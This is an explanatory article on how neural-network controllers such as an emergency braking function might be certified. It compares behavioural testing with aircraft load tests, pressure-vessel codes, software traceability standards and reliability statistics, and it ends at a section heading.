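# Certifying learned controllers: behavioural testing compared with codified standards and process

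## What certifying a learned controller involves

Certification is a written statement by an authority or another recognised body that a product meets specified requirements. Aircraft, cars, boilers and medical devices all go through some form of it. For most of its history, certification covered structures and machines, and later computer programs whose rules engineers had written line by line. Manufacturers now also build systems that learn their behaviour from data, most often neural networks, and want to use them where errors can injure people. A learned controller is a system of this kind that chooses actions, such as braking or steering a car or telling a pilot to climb. To certify one, someone has to decide what evidence is enough to let it act.

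### One braking function, built two ways

A controller takes in measurements and issues commands. A thermostat is one example, and a very small automatic braking function is another. Many times a second, the braking function receives the distance *d* to the obstacle ahead, the closing speed *v*, and the road grip *μ*, a friction coefficient of roughly 0.8 on dry asphalt and 0.2 on packed snow. Each time, it outputs "brake" or "do not brake".

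An engineer can write this function from school physics. A car that brakes at the limit of its grip loses speed at a rate of *μg*, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. If the obstacle stands still or keeps a constant speed, the car needs a distance of *v*²/(2*μg*) to cancel the closing speed. The engineer adds the ground covered during the brakes' reaction delay *t* and a safety margin *m*:

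brake if *d* ≤ *v*²/(2*μg*) + *vt* + *m*

At a closing speed of 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a margin of 2 metres, the function starts braking at a distance of about 21 metres on dry asphalt and about 64 metres on snow. Because each term has a meaning, a reviewer who finds the margin too small knows which number to change.

To build the trained version, a team first records thousands of moments from test drives, each with the three measurements and a note of whether the driver was braking. A neural network is a stack of simple arithmetic units whose connections carry adjustable numbers, called parameters. With three inputs, two layers of sixteen units and one output, it has 353 of them. Training starts from arbitrary values, then repeatedly compares the network's answers with the recorded ones and adjusts all 353 parameters slightly to reduce the mismatch.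 No one programs in the formula *v*²/(2*μg*). The network may closely match it where the recordings are dense but drift from it where they are sparse, such as on ice at high speed, and the parameters don't show where this happens. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, describe the change as one from deduction, in which programmers write the rules, to induction, in which training infers them from examples.

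With three clean inputs, there is little reason to prefer the network. A network is more useful earlier in the system, where the distance to a pedestrian has to come from a camera, because no engineer knows how to write rules for recognising pedestrians from pixels. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) documents one such system, which uses machine learning for pedestrian braking on country roads. It exists only in simulation, and its developers warn against ever putting it in a real vehicle.

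### What a certificate states

A certificate has the form: this design, in this operational design domain, meets these requirements, according to this body.

Fixing the design is straightforward for a formula. For the network, it means fixing one set of 353 numbers and the hardware that runs them. Training the network again on the same recordings, but from different starting values, would produce different numbers and so a different design. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) excludes models that keep learning in service, because such a system would soon be running an unverified version.

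The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. Performance requirements can apply to a narrow set of conditions. One example is UN Regulation 152, the international rule on emergency braking for cars and light vans, which is reproduced in full in the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), a consultation draft. The regulation's limits for braking behind another car apply on a flat, dry road, at 0°C or above, in at least 1,000 lux of light, without heavy rain or dense fog, on a straight course, with the car ahead in clear view. In those conditions, a normally loaded passenger car closing on another at 40 km/h must avoid contact. At 60 km/h, it may still hit the other car at up to 35 km/h.

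The requirement is weaker outside those conditions, where the system must not switch itself off or unreasonably change its control strategy. The manufacturer has to demonstrate this, and the testing body may add tests. The drafters admit in the introduction that the regulation "cannot cover all the traffic conditions and infrastructure features" in the approval process.

Requirements come from an analysis of what could go wrong. For example, the braking function could fail to brake, so that the car hits someone, or brake for no reason, so that the car behind hits it. Analysts grade each failure by severity, and the grade determines how rare it must be. In an illustrative table for an aircraft, Durand and colleagues allow a missed runway detection once in 10,000 approaches, but a potentially catastrophic wrong pitch angle only once in a billion, which is too rare to measure with test flights.

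The developer and the regulator then agree on a means of compliance, a method the regulator accepts for showing that a requirement is met. For "no contact at 40 km/h", this could be a track test with a soft dummy car. The test report is the evidence, and an official decides whether it shows that the requirement is met. The decision is an independent sign-off if the official is outside the development team and personally judges whether the evidence is enough.

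### Who decides, and what gives a rule its force

In type approval, a government authority approves a design before anyone may sell it. Under UN Regulation 152, the manufacturer applies for approval, provides documents on the basic design of the braking system, and submits a representative vehicle to a Technical Service, which conducts the approval tests. If the vehicle meets the requirements, the authority grants approval, and every car of that type carries a circled E with the number of the approving country.

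Under self-certification, the manufacturer itself declares that its product complies and can then sell it, though the authority may check afterwards. The United States works this way for cars, with requirements and test procedures written by its road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the 2024 rule that makes automatic emergency braking compulsory, the agency expects a car to pass every run of any test the agency chooses to carry out. It also warns that excessive false braking may count as a safety defect even if the car passes the tests. Manufacturers do not yet have to comply with the rule. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency proposed on 24 November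 2026 to move the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031.

Tambon and colleagues adopt a definition of certification that requires written assurance from a third party. A car certified only by its manufacturer does not meet this definition. Everyday usage is looser, so an outsider may not have checked a product described as "certified".

Professional bodies write standards, which, unlike laws, are not binding by themselves. Aviation relies largely on such standards. As Durand and colleagues explain, they have no legal force, but regulators accept them as means of compliance and agree with each applicant on which to use. Lawmakers can also make a standard part of a rule. NHTSA did this with an ISO standard on dummy vehicles, which made a method for measuring a dummy's radar reflection part of a federal requirement.

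The reference has to name a version, which can become outdated. In a draft amendment, the European Commission noted that EU vehicle law still referred to the original UN Regulation 152, which covers only collisions with cars, although a later series of amendments covers pedestrians and bicycles. The technical text can also be reused in another legal system. The Australian draft adopts the UN requirements, drops the clauses on applying for and granting UN approval, and replaces "Technical Service" with "Testing Facility".

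### How training breaks the link between requirement and code

Certifiers of conventional software rely on traceability. Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* describes the method familiar to NASA and the aviation industry. Engineers refine each requirement into what he calls an actionable specification, which is precise enough to determine whether a given output is right. Formally, the specification requires that if a condition ψ holds when the program starts, the program ends in a state where φ holds. Programmers turn the specification into code, and testers check that code. Under DO-178C, the main guidance for aircraft software, developers must be able to trace each requirement to the lines that implement it, the test cases for those lines and the test results. They must also be able to trace in the other direction, which reveals any line that serves no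 requirement.

The braking formula fits this scheme easily. "Brake earlier when grip is low" corresponds to the *μ* in the denominator. The program has one decision, and two tests cover both of its outcomes.

*ReqToCode* (2026), a paper on keeping traceability records inside the code itself, notes that traceability is mandatory in software for cars, medical devices and aircraft, but in practice the records drift from the code as both change, and the gaps surface at audits. An engineer can repair the records because each requirement can still be traced to specific lines of code.

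The trained network has no such line. The code that runs it only multiplies and adds, and could run a network for any other task. If the network brakes earlier on snow, that behaviour comes from all 353 parameters together. Durand and colleagues give several reasons why larger networks are harder to trace: they have millions of parameters, of which different subsets matter for different inputs; the values come from examples and correspond to no physical quantity; and the intermediate layers build up representations that people cannot read. Anyone tracing a parameter back to a requirement would first have to trace the training data to that requirement. Coverage measures also lose their meaning. Testers can easily find inputs that activate every unit in a network, but Goodloe doubts that they learn much from doing so.

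*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a report for the European aviation regulator that also calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". The paper then treats neural networks as systems that may give different outputs for the same input, which is wrong for a frozen network like the braking function. Its 353 fixed numbers produce the same output for the same input every time, and Durand and colleagues count such models as deterministic. The link is statistical because training makes a correct output likely for inputs that resemble the recordings but doesn't guarantee it for any of them.

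How much is lost depends on whether anyone can still write the specification. For the three-input function, a checker can still compare the network's answers with the formula. Nobody has an equivalent for camera input. Goodloe asks what could specify a hummingbird other than a very large set of pictures. He concludes that engineers should for now build those learned systems for which they have actionable specifications. Durand and colleagues, two of whom worked at the autonomous-flight company Xwing, would treat the network as a black box and certify it on measured performance, much as certifiers treat hardware. Xwing stood to gain from that approach, but the argument deserves consideration because a rule that admitted only readable models would also exclude those that perform best.

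### Evidence that could take its place

The most familiar evidence comes from testing the product. Testers drive a car fitted with the braking function at a dummy and record whether it stops. NHTSA also tests for needless braking by driving the car over a steel plate at 80 km/h, and between two stationary cars in the neighbouring lanes. An industry group, ASC, objected that a manufacturer could program a vehicle to pass any specific test of this kind. A learned controller might acquire the same flaw without anyone intending it, if its training data included a few hundred recordings of steel plates. NHTSA kept both tests. It acknowledged that it could not test every circumstance in which false braking may occur, but rejected this as a reason not to test any.

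Proof covers a whole range of inputs at once. A checker could try to show that the network answers "brake" for every distance up to 10 metres, every closing speed from 10 to 30 metres per second and every grip value from 0.1 to 1. If the inputs arrive as rounded numbers, the checker can instead test every combination. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) proposes running every allowed input through a small network, comparing each answer with a formal ground truth, and correcting the discrepancies. With distance in steps of 10 centimetres up to 200 metres, speed in steps of 0.1 metres per second up to 30, and grip in steps of 0.01 from 0.1 to 1, the braking function has about 55 million possible inputs, which an ordinary computer can work through in minutes. This is infeasible for a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, because the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits.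 Proof also can't detect a mistake in the property being proved. For example, a network that matches the braking formula perfectly will still brake too late if the sensor overstates the grip.

The process record shows how the developers worked. For the braking function, it would hold the hazard analysis, the reviews, the version of each dataset, the settings of each training run and the reasons for choosing one network over another. NHTSA asked whether such documents, kept under standards such as ISO 26262 on the functional safety of vehicle electronics, could replace its false-braking tests. Volkswagen and the supplier ZF supported the idea. The carmaker FCA opposed it, answering that a regulator needs to know only that a product meets a minimum requirement, not how it came to do so. Mitsubishi was also opposed, and pointed out that nobody can foresee and document every false alarm. Consumer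 Reports would accept documents as a supplement to tests. Durand and colleagues take a position close to FCA's for learned systems, because they think the finished model and a well-guarded test set are enough to verify performance.

Certification therefore depends heavily on the data. An auditor of the braking recordings would count how many come from roads with a grip below 0.3, check the sensors that made them, and look for drivers who habitually braked late, because the network will learn the habit. Durand and colleagues want a separate quality or certification team to keep the test set hidden from the developers. They also want the set to match the operational design domain, with rare cases weighted by how often they occur in operation. A good score then supports a claim about average performance across the conditions that someone identified in advance.

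Cars in service meet conditions that nobody listed. The maker can log each time the function brakes, and each crash in which it did not. Before release, engineers can run the network silently in cars that brake by the formula and collect the cases where the two disagree. They can also keep the formula as a run-time monitor that brakes whenever the network fails to, so part of the claim depends on a component they can still trace. But service data on rare events accumulate slowly, and each retraining makes it uncertain how much of the old record still counts.

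All of this evidence comes from particular cases, or from a property or list of conditions that somebody wrote down, and the car will meet situations outside them. If the formula is right at closing speeds of 50 and 55 km/h, the same physics makes it right at 53. A network that passes at 50 and 55 will probably pass at 53 too, but nobody can say why, and it would take an argument to show that it will even probably pass on an icy bend at dusk. The central question in certifying learned controllers is which evidence, alone or in combination, justifies a claim about untested situations.

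## Aircraft wings and pressure vessels: design codes and load tests

Structural engineers have long made claims about situations they never tested. An airliner flies through gusts and turns for decades, in combinations that nobody can list, yet its maker usually tests only one complete airframe to the required strength, in a rig on the ground. Aircraft and boiler makers both rely on a design code, which specifies loads, materials, margins and calculations, and on a load test, which exceeds the normal working load.

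### How an airliner's structure gets its certificate

Regulators require an airliner's structure to withstand two levels of load. Limit load is the largest load expected in service. Ultimate load is limit load multiplied by a factor of safety, which the US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets at 1.5 unless a specific rule says otherwise. The structure must withstand limit load without harmful permanent deformation. It may deform permanently at ultimate load, but it must hold for at least three seconds without failing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses almost the same wording under the same paragraph numbers in *CS 25.301 Loads*.

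A hypothetical 200-tonne airliner pulls up at 2.5 g, the usual limit manoeuvre for a large transport aircraft. Each wing carries half the aircraft's weight in level flight, about 0.98 meganewtons (MN), and so carries 2.45 MN at 2.5 g. If this lift acts on average 12 metres from the wing root, it produces an upward bending moment there of 2.45 × 12 = 29.4 MN·m. Each wing, with its engine and fuel, has a mass of 30 tonnes centred 10 metres from the root, which produces a downward moment of 7.35 MN·m at 2.5 g. The net limit moment is therefore about 22 MN·m, and the ultimate moment, 1.5 times as large, is about 33 MN·m.

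The upper skin of the wing resists this moment in compression and the lower skin in tension. If the two are 2 metres apart, each carries 33/2 = 16.5 MN. Over a skin 4.5 metres wide and 10 millimetres thick, the stress is about 368 megapascals (MPa). If panel tests show that the upper skin buckles at 390 MPa, the wing passes with a 6% margin.

Now suppose the airline loads 30 tonnes less fuel into the wings and 30 tonnes more cargo into the fuselage. The aircraft weighs the same, but each wing has 15 tonnes less fuel to counteract the lift. The ultimate moment rises to about 39 MN·m and the stress to 429 MPa, and the skin buckles. The lighter wing is therefore the critical case, which an engineer would miss by checking only full tanks.

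The Code of Federal Regulations' *14 CFR Part 25* requires proof for each critical loading condition, including symmetric manoeuvres, gusts, rolls, yaws, rudder reversals and engine failures. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Proof of Structure* (2014) calls compliance by test alone impractical in most cases. Most of the evidence is calculation, often with finite element models, which divide the structure into small pieces and compute the forces between them.

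How much testing a maker must add depends on how new the design is. The current US rule, *Proof of structure* in the Code of Federal Regulations, accepts analysis alone only for the kinds of structure on which experience has shown the method to be reliable. A new kind of wing normally needs tests up to ultimate load, but if the wing is very similar to one already tested, the maker can use the earlier results. A maker can also rely on tests alone, but they must then cover every critical load. If a metal part has no alternative path for the load, the FAA suggests raising the test loads by 15%, because other copies of the part may be weaker than the one tested.

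Engineers also check the calculated loads by putting strain gauges on a flying aircraft and comparing the measured loads with the predicted ones. EASA says these flights generally need not go beyond about 80% of limit load, so loads above the tested level are extrapolated. If the analysis underpredicts the loads, EASA wants the applicant to review the components of the analysis and not just apply a blanket correction.

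### Full-scale tests of the 777 and the A380

In 1995 Boeing loaded a complete 777 past the required 150% of limit load until the wings snapped, at 154% according to Boeing's *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995*. A result this close to the requirement is good design, because a much stronger wing would have been unnecessarily heavy.

The Airbus A380's wing broke just short of the required load in a test in February 2006, ATWOnline's *Other News* (2006) reported. It ruptured between the inboard and outboard engines at between 1.45 and 1.5 times limit load, after bending by 7.4 metres. In FlightGlobal's *Airbus A380 test wing breaks just below ultimate load target*, Airbus's engineering chief Alain Garcia said the result was within 3% of the target and showed that the finite element model was accurate. The model had predicted no margin at ultimate load because Airbus had trimmed the wing to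 save weight. Its error was small but unsafe, because it overestimated the wing's strength.

Garcia also expected "essentially no modifications" to production aircraft, because the broken wings were the first set built and Airbus had since refined the design. But Airbus later decided to add strips to some of the stringers, the stiffeners that run lengthwise inside the wing. FlightGlobal's *Airbus to reinforce part of A380 wing after March static test rupture* put the added weight at 30 kg for wings already built, with 16 kg from the strips and 14 kg from bolts. For later wings, designers planned to machine the extra strength into the parts. Max Kingsley-Jones reported in Flight International that EASA had approved Airbus's approach but not yet the interim modifications.

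Noël Forgeard, joint head of Airbus's parent company EADS, had already told Flight International that nobody would repeat the wing test. Airbus instead based its case on the reinforcement and on a model it had now calibrated against a broken wing. EASA awarded the type certificate on 12 December 2006, according to AINonline (2007).

The FAA's later guidance permits this kind of argument. After a failure below ultimate load, the applicant has to find the cause, and whether it must test again depends on how well it understands the failure and how far the test validates the analysis. Boeing was in a similar position in 2019, when its 777X failed at 1.48 times limit load. The Columbian reported that the underside of the fuselage had buckled just behind the wing in a test that simulated 3.75 g. The newspaper expected regulators to accept a local reinforcement backed by analysis. By contrast, after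 a test of the 787 exposed a weakness where the wing joins the body, Boeing engineers reinforced 34 places and loaded the airframe again, according to Aerospace Testing International.

### The boiler code and its inspectors

Boiler rules grew out of a far worse safety record. According to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), the United States had about 100,000 boilers by 1890, and many owners raised the pressure to get more work out of them. More than 2,000 boilers exploded in the decade after ASME's founding in 1880. In March 1905, a boiler explosion flattened a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. ASME published the first edition of its Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code ten years later, as a single 114-page book.

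The code now fills many volumes, but its basic method is to cap the stress in the wall. For most vessels, the allowable stress at ordinary temperatures is the lower of two figures: the steel's tensile strength divided by 3.5, and two thirds of its yield strength, the stress at which it starts to deform permanently. A common carbon steel has a tensile strength of 485 MPa and a yield strength of 260 MPa, which gives an allowable stress of 138 MPa. The minimum wall thickness *t* of a cylinder is then

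*t* = *PR*/(*SE* − 0.6*P*)

where *P* is the design pressure, *R* the inner radius, *S* the allowable stress and *E* a grade for the welded joint. A tank with a radius of 1 metre and a pressure of 2 MPa, about 20 times that of the atmosphere, needs a wall of 14.6 millimetres if the maker X-rays the main welds in full, which earns them a grade of 1. Without any X-rays the grade drops to 0.7 and the wall has to be 21 millimetres thick. Missing evidence has a price here, and the maker pays it in steel.

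The calculation is reliable only if the steel and welds are as strong as it assumes. The mill therefore certifies the chemical composition and measured strength of each batch, and the maker records which batch each plate came from. Welders must qualify by welding samples, which testers bend or X-ray, and the company must also qualify its welding procedure. The boiler rules in the Wisconsin Legislature's *PG-104 GENERAL* apply both qualification requirements to a boiler's external piping and let an inspector examine the work at any stage he chooses.

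The hydrostatic test comes last. The maker fills the vessel with water and raises the pressure to at least 1.3 times the maximum working pressure, or higher if the steel is weaker at its working temperature than at the test temperature. For the example tank, that means 2.6 MPa. The stress in the wall rises to 1.3 × 138 = 179 MPa, about 69% of yield, so a sound vessel returns to its original shape. Water is safer than air because it hardly compresses. Air at the same pressure would store more than a thousand times as much energy and release it violently if the wall split.

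The pressure test on a tank serves a different purpose from the load test on an airframe. The tank should not burst below about 3.5 times its working pressure, but a test at 1.3 times can't confirm that margin, which comes from the calculation and the steel certificate. The test can expose a leak, a bad weld or a plate of the wrong thickness. Makers run it on every vessel they sell, whereas the airframe that Boeing or Airbus takes to ultimate load never carries passengers.

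An outside inspector follows the whole process. The maker must keep the design calculations available and give this Authorised Inspector free access, according to training slides on the code, *Inspection Of Pressure Vessels To Asme Section Viii Div. 1* (2022). The inspector works for an agency accredited by ASME, such as LRQA (*Our ASME Authorisations*). A checklist from ASME (2026) requires these inspectors to hold a commission from the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors and to be free of commercial and financial pressure. The maker still hires and pays the agency, so the inspector's independence depends on how much the agency values its accreditation and how much the inspector values the commission.

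### Why one test supports so much

On its own, a static test shows that one airframe held one pattern of forces for three seconds. Engineers can extend that result to a whole fleet only because of what they know about structures in general.

Engineers know how metal fails. Below yield, doubling the load roughly doubles the stress, and strain gauges all over the airframe let engineers compare the model's predictions with measurements at each point. Good agreement supports the model, which engineers then use for cases that nobody tested. Knowing how metal behaves also helps with repairs, and Airbus could strengthen its wing with 30 kg of metal because adding strips in one area leaves the rest of the wing mostly unchanged.

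A structure that holds a high load will normally hold a lower one of the same kind. A wing that survives upward bending at 3.75 g should also survive it at 3 g or 2 g, so one test result covers a range of upward bending loads. It doesn't cover twisting, which is a different kind of load.

The critical load cases are also few. Engineers may compute thousands of combinations of speed, weight, fuel and gust, but each one produces a handful of forces and moments at any section of the wing, and only the extremes matter. The FAA and EASA let a manufacturer combine several cases, each critical for a different part of the structure, in one test.

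Aircraft that carry passengers have to match the one tested in the rig. Inspectors check materials, dimensions and joints against the approved drawings, and the allowances for weak batches of metal cover the remaining variation.

Even for wings, repeated small loads can crack a part that survived a single large one, so holding 3.75 g once proves little about 20,000 ordinary flights. Manufacturers therefore run a separate fatigue test. According to Boeing's *777 Quality Information*, the 777's test used 100 hydraulic actuators and lasted from 1995 to 1997. EASA requires a limit, in flights or flying hours, up to which the evidence from such tests holds, though it may issue the certificate before the test is complete if it has approved a plan for the rest.

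The A380's fatigue test revealed cracks in a front spar, one of the main beams of the wing, according to a directive from EASA. Airlines have since found cracks in other spars on aircraft in service. EASA linked the severity of cracks in the outer rear spars to how long an aircraft had been parked in harsh conditions, Airlinerwatch (2023) reported. Neither kind of test rig reproduces years of parking. In June 2026, EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2026) ordered special inspections of the middle spars on 16 aircraft, five of them before their next passenger flight. A later directive added more aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *More A380s Need Urgent Wing Spar Inspections, EASA Says*.

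Load tests also don't cover loads that nobody has thought of. In 1959 and 1960 two Lockheed Electra airliners crashed after losing a wing in flight. Investigators found that a wobbling propeller and engine could make the wing flutter until it broke, which the designers had not anticipated. A static test to a higher load would not have revealed the problem, because flutter depends on speed, stiffness and damping. Lockheed had to modify the whole fleet.

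### The same reasoning applied to the braking network

Suppose the braking network passes a test at 21 metres on dry asphalt, closing at 15 metres per second. No theory of how networks fail predicted that pass, so the pass can't confirm one, and engineers can infer little from it about braking at 18 metres. Engineers can sometimes prove properties of a finished network, as others have done for aircraft collision avoidance, but such a proof is separate evidence from the test. Repairs are also harder, because if the network fails on snow, the team will probably retrain it, and the earlier passes will then be results for a different design. Most of what Airbus had measured on its wing still applied after the repair.

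Braking situations can be ranked by severity, because a shorter distance, a higher closing speed or lower grip makes the need to brake more urgent. The formula follows this ranking, so if it brakes at 21 metres it also brakes at 18. Ordinary training doesn't force a network to do the same. It could brake at 21 metres and at 15 but not at 18, if the training recordings were unusual around 18 metres. Camera images can't be ranked the way loads of 2 g and 3 g can, and nobody has a method for reducing all possible images to a few critical ones.

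A tiny change in input can flip the formula's answer too, but only at the threshold, which an engineer can calculate. A network's answer can flip elsewhere, and researchers have repeatedly made image networks change their answers by altering pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

Unlike a wing, a network can be copied exactly. Every car can carry an identical copy, which needs no allowance for weak batches and doesn't suffer from fatigue, although the car's cameras still get dirty and its tyres wear. But every copy also has the same mistakes, so a lack of training data on icy roads affects every car when the roads ice over, whereas a bad weld endangers only one vessel.

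### Networks with built-in limits

A designer can answer some of these objections by building the missing properties into the network. One such property is a monotonic response, meaning that the output can only move in one direction as an input rises. For example, the braking network could compute a score and brake when it is above zero. The designer could reverse the signs of the distance and grip inputs, allow no negative connection weights, and use only units whose output never falls as their input rises. The score could then never drop when the obstacle gets closer, the closing speed rises or the road gets more slippery.

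A single test then covers many other cases, as a load test does. A network that brakes at 21 metres must also brake at every shorter distance, at every higher speed and on every slipperier road. The rounded inputs described earlier give 27,300 pairs of speed and grip. Each pair needs only two runs, one at the longest distance where the car must brake and one at the shortest where it must not, for a total of 54,600 runs instead of about 55 million.

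If the inputs are not rounded, the guarantee between grid points is looser. For a speed just under 15.1 metres per second and a grip just above 0.20, the nearest useful test is at 15.0 and 0.21. The network could brake up to 3.5 metres late, exceeding the formula's 2-metre margin, so testers would need a finer grid for snow.

The other option is bounded sensitivity, a guaranteed limit on how fast the score can change. Each layer of a network can enlarge the difference between two inputs by at most some factor, and with the usual types of unit, the whole network can enlarge it by at most the product of these factors. Designers can keep the factors small during training. If the score is +0.5 at 15 metres and can change by at most 0.1 per metre, the network is guaranteed to brake at every distance between 10 and 20 metres, as long as speed and grip stay the same.

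Both guarantees have limitations. With the most common kind of unit, which outputs zero for any negative sum, a network without negative weights can only produce a score that curves upwards. The braking formula has that shape, but many functions don't, and they need more elaborate designs. The designer also has to know the safe direction in advance. Steering has no such direction, because a left turn can be correct in one situation and fatal in another.

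Bounded sensitivity helps least near the threshold, where the score is close to zero and each test covers very few nearby inputs. A tight bound can also stop a network from reacting sharply to small differences that matter, and image networks with such guarantees have generally been less accurate than unrestricted ones. If each test covers a tenth of the range of every input, a network with three inputs needs 1,000 tests, and one that takes a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels needs 10 to the power of 10,000. A guarantee for small pixel changes would also not cover a pedestrian taking one step to the side, because many pixels would change by a large amount.

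A designer can use one network to estimate the distance from the camera image and a monotonic function to determine when to brake. Testers can then reason about the braking decision much as they would about a wing. They still need separate evidence that the camera network is accurate, because the car will brake too late if the network overestimates the distance.

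## Flight software: why process standards took over from testing

Tests of conventional software lacked most of what makes a wing test informative long before neural networks were proposed for cockpits. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that a program's output can jump when its input barely changes, and that programs fail on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, not because some load is too high. Testers therefore can't run a program at 1.5 times its normal load and conclude that it is safe at normal load. They can only run it in realistic conditions and count the failures. Because failures of critical flight software have to be so rare that this takes far too long, aviation regulators chose to control how developers work.

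### A target of one in a billion

US rules require any failure condition that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) interprets this as a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less.

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that airliners had about one severe accident per million flight hours, and that the design of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. From this they derived a limit of one systems-related accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically in at most 100 ways and divided the limit equally among them, which allowed each type of failure once per billion flight hours.

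The target comes from round guesses, but it is not absurdly strict. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The FAA has kept the target because aircraft designed to it have been acceptably safe. The FAA also forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure.

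### How long a test would have to run

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate *r* per hour. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−*rT*). A system that fails exactly once in a billion hours therefore has a 37% chance of getting through a billion-hour test, so passing that test would prove little. For confidence *C*, the test has to be long enough that a system at the limit would pass with a probability of only 1 − *C*:

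e^(−*rT*) = 1 − *C*, and so *T* = −ln(1 − *C*)/*r*

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3. With *r* at one in a billion, the test takes 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would need 340 years. If the system fails once during the test, the same confidence requires a total of about 4.7 billion hours.

The same reasoning works for separate trials, such as landings or braking tests. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. If there are no failures in *n* trials, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/*n*. If the braking network stops the car in all 3,000 test runs, its makers can claim with the same confidence that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such situations.

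The formula depends on three assumptions, all of which are hard to meet with learned controllers. First, the failure rate must stay constant. Second, test conditions must occur as often as they will in service, because a program gives the same wrong answer to the same input every time, and its failures look random only because its inputs vary. Summer test drives therefore can't establish a failure rate for winter. Third, the system must not change. After a code fix or a new training run, the count starts again unless someone can show that the earlier results still apply.

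### Attempts to shorten the test

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) examined ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They began with a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers would wait 10 billion hours on average to see it fail once. Even if they ran 10,000 copies at the same time, the average wait would be 114 years.

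Faster simulation can in principle shorten the wait. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the wait drops to 1.3 years. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs every second, and a person or program has to judge whether each answer is right. Computers have since become much faster and cheaper. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that very long simulated tests are now feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator and the program that checks the answers can be trusted.

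Another approach extrapolates from debugging. Testers repeatedly run a program until it fails and then fix the fault, and a statistical model predicts how much further repairs will improve reliability. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to a program whose failure probability had fallen from 98% per input to less than 0.1% over six repairs. The model predicted that the program would reach the aviation target after 23 repairs. But the less often a fault causes a failure, the longer it takes to find, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. The model also assumes that no repair introduces a new fault.

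Engineers have also tried installing several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and using the majority output. If each of three versions fails once in a million inputs, and they fail independently, at least two fail together about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and far more failures coincided than would be expected if they were independent. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason: some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. The same probably applies to neural networks trained on similar data, since a pedestrian half hidden by glare is hard for all of them to detect.

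A manufacturer can't establish independence by testing either. Butler and Finelli describe versions that fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run them for 100 years, most likely see no joint failure, and conclude that the system was more than 300 times safer than it is. Butler and Finelli liked neither of the only two options they saw, which were to accept a failure rate high enough to measure or to give up measuring the rate.

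### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief and updates it as evidence comes in. Their observer knows nothing about a program and considers every failure rate equally plausible. The program then runs for *t*₀ hours without failing. Low rates now look more plausible than high ones, because a program with a high rate would probably have failed by now. Averaged over all possible rates, the chance that it survives another *t* hours is

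*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

This is one half when *t* = *t*₀. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 91% chance of lasting another 100 hours, a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000, and a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. An observer who wants an even chance that the program will run for another billion hours without failing must first see a billion failure-free hours, or begin with a strong belief that the program is good.

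Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers are never completely ignorant about a program they are testing. But they point out that changing the starting assumption slightly to reflect this can't close a gap of several orders of magnitude. Nearly all the confidence in the program would have to come from what the engineers believed before testing, and somebody would have to justify that belief.

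### The same calculation for cars

Fatal crashes are much more common than catastrophic aircraft failures, so cars need less testing to show that they meet the accepted rate. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, started from the US rate in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than this, self-driving cars would have to cover 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

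Measuring the rate takes much longer than bounding it. If the cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, estimating the rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which the same fleet would take 400 years to drive. Injuries are easier to study. Human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to bound the injury rate.

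Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015. Robotaxis have since driven distances on the scale Kalra and Paddock calculated, but they were already carrying passengers as they did, and their software changed along the way.

### What DO-178C requires instead

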